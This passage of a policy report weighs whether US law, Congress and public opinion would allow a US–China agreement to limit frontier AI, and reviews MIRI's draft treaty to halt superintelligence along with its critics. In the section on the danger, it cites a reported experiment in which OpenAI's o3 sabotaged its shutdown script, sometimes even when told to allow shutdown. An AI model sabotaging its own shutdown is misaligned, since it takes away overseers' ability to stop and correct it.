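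The order provides for only a limited review. A model counts as "covered" only for its skill at cyberattacks, not for deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. The order does not let the government block a release if it dislikes what it finds. Under one clause, the section on frontier models creates no authority for mandatory licensing or permits. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) nonetheless calls the order the most comprehensive step on AI governance of Trump's second term, and notes that the White House denied it was conducting oversight of AI models.

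That denial became harder to believe ten days after the signing, when the government imposed its month-long restriction on foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Any company would then have had good reason to think it could not safely skip a voluntary review. By September the German Marshall Fund was calling the scheme "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'".

Supporters of a deal with China can take some encouragement from this. Within a year of saying that release decisions were up to developers, the White House interfered with one because of what a new model could do. Its position may shift again after a worse shock. But the restriction applied to foreigners' access, which was compatible with protecting the American lead, so it is weak evidence that Trump would accept a rule that held back American developers at home.

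### The statements of September 2026

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology less than an hour earlier. Trump compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years. Borenstein points out that the UN climate report Trump had in mind made no such prediction.

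In the same speech, Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new official name for AI because, he said, "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said "whoever wins super intelligence wins". No official transcript was available when Stan wrote, and news outlets' versions of the remarks differ in places, so the quoted wording may not be exact. Trump had told reporters in Ireland much the same thing earlier that month.

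The phrase "globalist scheme" suggests the UN and might not cover a private bargain between Washington and Beijing. Trump's post on the morning of 24 September is a better guide to a bilateral deal, because he was writing about that day's meeting with Xi. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) carries the text). The June order gives some idea of what he meant, since it makes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers a priority. Prosecution may deter criminals, but it does little about a model that acts without anyone's instructions.

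By then Bessent had already proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg takes this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match. They differ in tone but little in substance, because an alert channel wouldn't require any American company to slow down. Trump could therefore approve it that same week without going back on anything he had said. Bessent kept to the same position in November, when he told an audience in New York that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times reported.

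American accounts of what China accepts need more caution. ABC News reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the name "super intelligence". But the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's list of the summit's results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only the term "AI".

### Treasury and Commerce

Officials in the administration have disagreed openly about chips. In November 2026, Bessent spoke of differences between his department and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department over chip restrictions. His remarks followed a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. On 20 November Bessent played down the differences, saying officials were "all committed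 to following President Trump's instructions".

The two departments' different responsibilities would make some friction likely under any secretaries. Bessent negotiates tariffs and investment with Beijing, and describes the aim as "to de-risk, not to decouple". Commerce runs the export controls that Beijing most wants Washington to relax. The June order also gave the Treasury a larger part in AI safety. Commerce's testing centre had the lead on frontier models in the 2025 plan, but under the order the Treasury designs the review with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and Commerce is one of several bodies they consult. Bessent is therefore involved in both testing American models and negotiating with China, which may be one reason his offers to Beijing concern testing and alerts.

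A shift in the balance between the two departments could change which chips China can buy. It probably would not lead to a limit on American developers, because Bessent, who is more engaged with Beijing, also wants American laboratories to keep their lead.

### What the Biden administration wanted

Some of these positions are older than Trump's second term. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. In November 2024 Biden and Xi reached the agreement on AI in nuclear command that *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes as the basis for wider military talks. Biden also refused to let China buy the chips most useful for frontier training, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, which City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge* describes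 as essential. Both administrations have favoured testing frontier models, keeping humans in charge of the gravest military decisions, and restricting China's access to chips, which Feith calls "years of bipartisan policy". They differ most over regulation at home. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which his Action Plan describes as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime". Trump has been more generous on chips in one respect, since he licenses the H200, an improved version of the H100 that Biden withheld. A Democratic successor might regulate American companies more but would probably keep the chip controls.

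### Terms the White House has accepted, and terms it has rejected

The White House has accepted or offered these:

- A regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI.
- A direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.
- An exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected.
- Human involvement in major military decisions.
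- A federal review of American models that are highly capable at cyberattacks, on a voluntary basis and for up to 30 days.
- Licensed sales to China of chips no more advanced than the H200.

It has rejected these:

- International control of AI, whether through the UN or another global body.
- A slowdown of American frontier development, and more generally any limit that officials think would narrow the lead over China.
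- New guardrails as a result of the September 2026 summit, beyond the enforcement of existing law.
- A mandatory licence for new models under the June 2026 order. A later order or a new law could still create one.
- Chinese access to chips better than the H200, including by renting them in other countries.

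## What American law, Congress and public opinion would allow

A president could legally promise to limit American AI alongside China's through a treaty, an agreement that both houses of Congress approve, or a commitment the president makes alone. The president has the most freedom when a promise concerns only the government's own conduct, but a limit on frontier AI would mainly restrain private companies.

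### Three ways to make a commitment

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 attend. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept before ratifying. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that a ratified treaty binds the United States under international law and that some provisions also become federal law immediately.

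Leaving a treaty is easier than joining one. The Constitution doesn't say who may end a treaty, and presidents have done so alone. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan when he recognised Beijing, and the Supreme Court threw out a challenge from members of Congress in 1979. Congress can also override a treaty with a later law, although the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out that this puts the United States in breach of the treaty.

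An agreement approved by Congress needs a majority in each house, but opponents in the Senate can usually force a vote that takes 60 senators to win. The agreement has the same standing as a federal law, and Congress can write the exit terms. When Congress authorised membership of the World Health Organization, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice. Congress has approved at least one arms control agreement this way, the 1972 SALT I agreement on American and Soviet missiles, which was a five-year stopgap. It also asked the president to ensure that any later treaty did not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Senators might well object on similar grounds to a compute cap that let China catch up.

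The president can also act alone, through a binding executive agreement or a political statement with no legal force. A binding agreement has to rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and courts have held that federal law overrides it on matters that belong to Congress. A political statement, such as the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, needs nobody's approval. A president can drop either without asking Congress.

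Congress at least gets to see some of these promises. A 2022 law requires the State Department to report significant non-binding arrangements to congressional leaders every month and publish most of them. Arrangements that rest on military or intelligence powers are exempt, so an incident channel might have to be disclosed if the Treasury ran it but might be exempt if the National Security Agency did.

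State Department rules list eight factors for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement. They include how much a commitment would affect the nation as a whole, whether it would affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation and what Congress prefers. By most of these factors, a long-lasting compute cap looks like a treaty and an alert channel does not.

### Arms limits and private companies

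A law dating from 1961, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, further restricts the president. It forbids any action that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless a treaty or a further act of Congress authorizes it. The Senate went further when it consented to several arms control treaties, declaring that it would consider such limits only as treaties, which would rule out the SALT I route.

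It is unclear whether a general-purpose AI model counts as an armament. A cap on training runs at OpenAI or Google would not obviously limit weapons, even though the armed forces use such models. A ceiling on all the compute in the country, including the Pentagon's, would come much closer to doing so. A president could also argue that a non-binding pledge does not "obligate" the United States to do anything. The courts might never settle these questions. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement argued that it should have been a treaty, an appeals court held that whether it had to be one was a political question.

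Even a ratified treaty would not necessarily bind Anthropic or Nvidia. Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money or create crimes, because those powers belong to Congress. An enforceable compute cap would need inspectors, money to pay them, a right to enter data centres and penalties for companies that exceeded it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had the same problem, since it allows international inspectors into privately owned chemical plants. The Senate consented to it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the main implementing law until October 1998. Mulligan notes that a country that joins an agreement but fails to pass the laws it requires can be in default under international law. Eighteen months is a long time in AI, and if American laboratories could keep training larger models while Congress argued about penalties, Beijing would have a good excuse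 to let Chinese laboratories do the same.

Existing powers probably do not let a president order laboratories to stop training. Export controls, which the government used on Claude Fable 5, cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they do not apply to a training run inside an American data centre. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress, and an order to stop training would probably face the same objection. Companies could agree to stop voluntarily, but the limit would last only as long as they wanted it to.

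### The test ban vote and the new Senate

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty shows that a president can negotiate a limit and then fail to get it ratified. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, in September 1996. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 needed for approval. Only four Republicans voted in favour.

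Opponents of the test ban treaty doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions, and they worried that American warheads would become unreliable without testing. Opponents of a compute cap could similarly argue that China could hide a training run and that the United States would lose a capability it might need. Timing also contributed to the treaty's defeat. Republican leaders scheduled the vote at short notice, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay. The defeat had less practical effect than the vote suggests, because the United States had already stopped explosive testing in 1992 and did not resume it for at least another quarter of a century. This restraint lasted without the treaty because successive presidents saw little need to test. Similar restraint would be harder to achieve with AI, because companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving it.

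The Senate elected in November 2026 is more promising than the one Clinton faced. Democrats will have 56 seats, counting two senators who caucus with them, according to the Associated Press count reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). A treaty limiting compute would need 11 of the 44 Republicans if every Democrat supported it, and one more for each Democrat who voted no.

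Past arms control votes help show whether 11 is realistic. The table applies the share of Republicans who supported each treaty to the new Senate, and assumes that every Democrat votes in favor.

| Treaty | Share of Republicans in favour | Republican votes in the new Senate | Total, with 67 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 79 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 59 |
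| New START, 2010 | 31% | 14 | 70 |

On this arithmetic, a compute treaty could pass comfortably or fail by eight votes. But none of the three treaties was a bargain with China alone, and recent votes on China suggest the lower figure is the better guide. In April 2024 the Senate voted 79 to 18 for a package that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, although the package also contained aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, so the vote is an imperfect measure of senators' views on China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill restricting chip sales to China. The TikTok provision and the chip bill both put the burden mostly on China. Congress has never voted on a limit that would bind both American and Chinese AI developers.

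Senators of both parties are friendlier to domestic AI rules. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A joint compute cap would need senators who both favour regulating AI and are willing to trust an arrangement with Beijing, and Democrats cannot be counted on to trust one. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Democrats, led by Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Elizabeth Warren, pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September visit. If eight Democrats voted against a treaty, it would need the votes of 19 Republicans, or 43% of the Republicans in the Senate.

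An agreement approved by both houses would be easier to pass than a treaty. If all 56 Democratic senators voted for it, it would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, plus a majority in the House. It would still have to overcome the Senate's declared preference for handling arms control by treaty, and the president would have to support it.

On the third of the five tests, a legally binding limit on American developers therefore scores 0 for now, because nobody can identify enough votes in Congress to pass it. A presidential pledge based on voluntary company promises could score 1, since it could begin without Congress but would need a law to last.

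### What Congress is doing about chips and AI

Congress is much closer to restricting China's AI than to restricting America's. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers both versions.

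Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the three chip measures in the defence bill, which removed the last obstacle. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the leaders of both houses had already agreed. The most important measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Congress had yet to hold its final votes, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

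Trump's officials already refuse to sell Blackwell chips to China, so the act would change little at first. But at least until the ban expired, it would stop a president from offering Beijing the chips in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. They are the most valuable thing Washington could offer in such a "chips for safety" bargain.

Talks could still continue. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that members of Congress who want tougher export controls can also support cooperation on safety, and they cite Chris McGuire, who wants both. But their argument covers exchanges of technical advice, and a member who accepts those has no particular reason to accept a cap on American training runs.

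Bills that would restrain American developers have made less progress. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one that would make companies submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Congress had not passed it a year later. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

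Johnson said on 13 September that people should "resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He told CNN the same day that regulation would let China overtake the United States (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he said a moratorium would cost the country its lead, with "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He also said companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves, although a group of chatbot subscribers sued four of them that same week for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

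The argument holds against an American moratorium that China ignores, but it doesn't directly answer a proposal for both countries to stop. Johnson seemed to see some room for that, because he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". But he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, and without a shared way to check on Chinese laboratories, a joint moratorium would look to him like a unilateral one. He was more open to domestic rules, and called independent auditors and transparency from developers good ideas. Neither would slow developers down, but a later compute cap would need audited records of training runs, among other things.

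### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has used its control of budgets to restrict cooperation with China. Since 2011 its spending laws have included a clause, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, that stops NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their money to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allows it. Either agency can also go ahead if it certifies in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the activity would not pass sensitive technology to China or involve officials with a direct part in human rights abuses. NASA used this exception in 2019 to exchange information about a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon.

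The White House science office tested the clause almost immediately, spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials in 2011. That September, the Justice Department argued that Congress could not use its control of money to stop the president from conducting diplomacy, but Congress's auditors concluded in October that the office had broken the law. No court resolved the disagreement.

The clause does not cover the Treasury, the State Department or the Commerce Department's model testers, so it does not restrict the present dialogue. It would keep the White House science office out of a joint research project, and Congress could copy its wording into other agencies' budgets. A president might successfully claim a constitutional right to talk to Beijing, but Congress would have to appropriate money every year to run a shared laboratory.

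### Industry money

AI companies have become much more active in Washington. OpenAI, for example, reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Lobbying disclosures list total spending and the issues discussed but don't break down spending by issue, so they can't be used to work out how much companies spent lobbying for or against cooperation with China.

The AI industry spends heavily on elections and funds both sides of the debate over regulation, though it gives more to the side that wants lighter rules. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It wants light national rules to replace separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote a New York law on frontier AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to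 Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

The chip companies Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the China provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They would like to sell more to China, so they may welcome warmer relations, but a compute cap would shrink their market in both countries. They had failed to stop the chip measures by early December, which shows that wealthy companies can lose in Congress when their opponents can invoke China. Opponents of a joint limit would use the same argument against the people making it.

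### What the polls measure

Public concern about AI far exceeds congressional action on it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while only 8% thought development was too slow. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, 80% chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose speed.

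Those answers are good evidence that voters would accept some slowing, but neither question was about an agreement with China. The nearest evidence comes from separate polls on AI regulation and on China. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which shows people arguments for and against a policy before asking about it, found that majorities of both parties favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. In 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53% of Americans preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% a year earlier. But 77% told the Pew Research Center that year that they had an unfavourable view of the country.

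Even taken together, these numbers don't show that Americans want a deal. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, children or electricity bills, which a limit on frontier training would do little about, and may also doubt that China would keep its word. To measure support properly, pollsters would have to describe the inspections, say what American companies would have to give up, and tell respondents that critics expect China to cheat. Support would probably fall with each added detail, and again once party leaders took sides.

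General public support can do little to get a treaty ratified. Polls in 1999 found that about four in five Americans favoured the test ban treaty, but it still fell 19 votes short in the Senate, where few members expected to lose their seats over it. The Democratic gains of 2026 don't show a mandate on AI either, since Peltola won the last of them with a campaign about the cost of living in Alaska.

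### Shocks and hawkish presidents

Supporters of a large agreement can reply that political barriers like these sometimes weaken quickly. The Senate approved the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and Ronald Reagan, long known for his distrust of Moscow, signed the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. A leader known for toughness can vouch for a deal more credibly than a conciliatory one. Mattes and Weeks found support for this in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), where Americans in a survey experiment judged a hawkish president less harshly than a dovish one for making peace with a rival.

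Trump fits that description better than most. If he signed a compute treaty in 2027, many Democrats would like its contents and many Republicans would hesitate to defy him. Republicans in Congress mostly went along when he declined to enforce the TikTok law that many of them had voted for. Eleven Republican votes would then be quite plausible, and the obstacle would be persuading Trump to seek the treaty. A treaty from Trump is therefore easier to imagine in this Senate than one from a Democratic successor.

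Shocks are less dependable, because they make politicians want to act but don't determine what they do. Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. The AI incidents of summer 2026 have had mixed effects. They made Johnson more willing to discuss audits, but he also used the occasion to warn against a moratorium. The measures that advanced furthest in Congress that autumn would keep chips from China. A worse accident might lead to a treaty, but it could just as easily lead to a tighter embargo if Americans blamed a Chinese model for it.

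## A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest draft of such a treaty in November 2025. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That version's drafters wrote that they were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues also call their numbers guesses and expect governments to split the contents among several agreements.

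### What the draft would do

The draft has fifteen articles, many of them modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence or allowing work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system has this ability. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so in practice members would argue about chips, training runs and research papers.

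The United States and China would run the arrangement as the only founding members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, interpret the rules and propose new limits. Its director-general could change a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote, even on amendments, unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power over AI lies. Beijing would have to give up its preference for a framework centred on the UN, though it would gain a veto over American AI.

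Article IV would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times the limit for new runs, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by the middle of that year. Companies could keep running their existing models. For a new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors could refuse. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

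Enforcing the ban requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility open to inspection. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it would be hard to break the ban using the smaller clusters left outside these facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't check.

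Taiwan complicates this because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips and Beijing claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

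### The ban on research

Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips, better ways of manufacturing them, and methods for training models outside monitored sites. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Members could not allow anyone to teach, publish or fund the forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

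The two governments would verify the ban by monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside organisations that the officials considered risky. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but the drafters acknowledge that agencies might miss a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers.

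The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private company creates it. Nobody knows whether that is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would affect many more people and much more commercial work, so someone would almost certainly challenge it in court.

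### Countries that stay out, and how the halt would end

Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and to the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Article XII justifies this as self-defence and forbids other members to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Article XII also applies to members that cheat, so on paper it would permit an American attack on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese attack on an American one. Either attack would risk war with a nuclear power, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker countries.

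The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build it. Meeting these conditions might take decades. Because the council would decide by consensus, either government could prolong the halt after the other had decided it was safe to end it.

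A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. It would also remain open to attack if it started work on superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that these terms go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. Winning support for them in Washington would be hard, because presidents are used to leaving treaties when they like.

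### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but expected that to change once leaders understood the danger. There has been a little movement since. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it permanently in the United States. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, the bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years and makes a worldwide ban an aim of American policy. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

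But the bill had no number, committee or list of cosponsors when Sanders and Casar announced it, according to the trade news site Forkast. That same week, all G20 members, including the United States and China, had endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI.

Because the political will is missing, the drafters also describe a gradual route, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. It starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then make yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and data centres, and give advance notice of large training runs. Neither would accept a limit on its own development until the third of six stages. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resembles the hotlines that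 the drafters say governments could set up immediately.

Delay would quickly weaken the plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same degree of control, the treaty would have to lower its limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. A single idea can speed up this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

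The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models probably couldn't speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. That assumption, too, is less safe at the end of 2026, and the treaty would let companies keep running the models they already have. If those models can do useful research, inspectors would need to know what each one is working on, which is much harder to establish than whether a training run is under way.

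### Rival drafts

Other drafts would allow more development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let companies keep training powerful models as long as they passed audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would run the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. MIRI's draft instead limits training runs automatically, based on their size.

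This would burden the companies less and might be easier to sign, but it relies on science that is still immature. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British institute's view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also list institutes in seven places, none in China, so the network would need a Chinese member that American auditors trusted.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a prohibition more like MIRI's, but its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, would have the United States ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition abroad. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) gives China no special role. It proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders, and does not mention air strikes. Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation. *An international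 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier treaty text by Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have all members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. That is fairer to smaller countries than a council of two, but it would also let more governments delay changes.

### The danger, and whether one country could prevent it

The argument for a treaty depends on four claims:

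- Superintelligence could be catastrophic if someone builds it too soon.
- No country can prevent that alone.
- Inspectors could check that a halt was real.
- Both governments would prefer a halt to a race.

Even fierce opponents of a treaty accept that the technology is dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The harder question is whether the danger justifies a halt that might last decades and would certainly delay useful inventions. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risk regulators accept elsewhere. But the 10% figure comes from opinion surveys, whereas regulators of reactors and chemicals can use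 accident records and engineering tests.

A sceptic might accept the danger but still want a much shorter pause, in which cautious developers used early AI systems to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think those systems might be too weak or too untrustworthy for the job. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders could cut short if alignment turned out to be easy. That is sensible advice under uncertainty, but their own voting rule undermines it by requiring both governments to agree to end the halt early.

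The claim that no country can prevent superintelligence alone rests on the estimate that China would catch up in about six months if the US paused. Tighter chip controls might lengthen that period. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and cite estimates that the West's control of the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. With that much time, a cautious American government could slow its own companies without Beijing's cooperation.

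This is the best alternative to a treaty, although Dodge and Hochberg themselves want American companies to go as fast as possible. It would need much better enforcement than exists today. They mention a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. This alternative would also leave the United States free to build superintelligence whenever a president chose, so it would do little to reassure anyone who fears an American accident as much as a Chinese one.

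### Whether inspectors could check a halt

Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible. Arms inspectors count things, but people can use the same AI model for legal work, phishing and protein design within a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a strong argument against a treaty that tries to separate military from civilian uses of AI. MIRI's draft avoids much of the problem because it would limit the training of all large models, whatever their purpose. Training with 2025 methods also needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so inspectors could allow a data centre to run models while making it very hard to train them there.

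Finding hidden chips is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. On their assumptions about chip speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. It would need more than three years to reach 10^26, the threshold for reporting a training run under President Biden's 2023 executive order. Inspectors could therefore stop a secret race at the largest scale, but they might well miss a secret model comparable to the best of 2025.

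### The cheating objection

Dodge and Hochberg say that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They also think that China favours limits because it is behind in models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit frontier work in autocratic countries at "essentially zero".

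Scher and colleagues start from the same distrust. Their draft would let each government check compliance itself, without having to trust the other or even a neutral agency. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run, and each country would also run its own checks using its intelligence services. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. Members would promise not to hide sites from each other's satellites and to give asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

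The Soviet record offers some support for this approach. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspections, and Moscow ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after signing it. The 1987 missile treaty let American inspectors watch a Soviet missile plant around the clock and, in some cases, X-ray the vehicles leaving it, which made some kinds of cheating much harder. Both governments destroyed the missiles they had promised to destroy, and the treaty lasted three decades before the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

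But the draft has a serious gap, because either country could block inspections on its own territory. If American intelligence suspected a secret data centre in China, inspectors could visit only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, and China would sit on the council. The idea of these "challenge inspections" comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. With only two council members, MIRI's draft would need a rule that neither could block a visit to its own territory, and both militaries would find that very hard to accept.

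Even if inspectors catch a violation, it may go unpunished. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to punish them. This is a better argument than their claim about hidden cheating, because no inspection can fix a lack of will. China could veto any penalty that the council proposed against it, so Washington's realistic response would be to leave the treaty and resume training. That threat might deter China from cheating if inspectors noticed early, since the United States has so many more chips, but it would deter much less if China had already gained a year.

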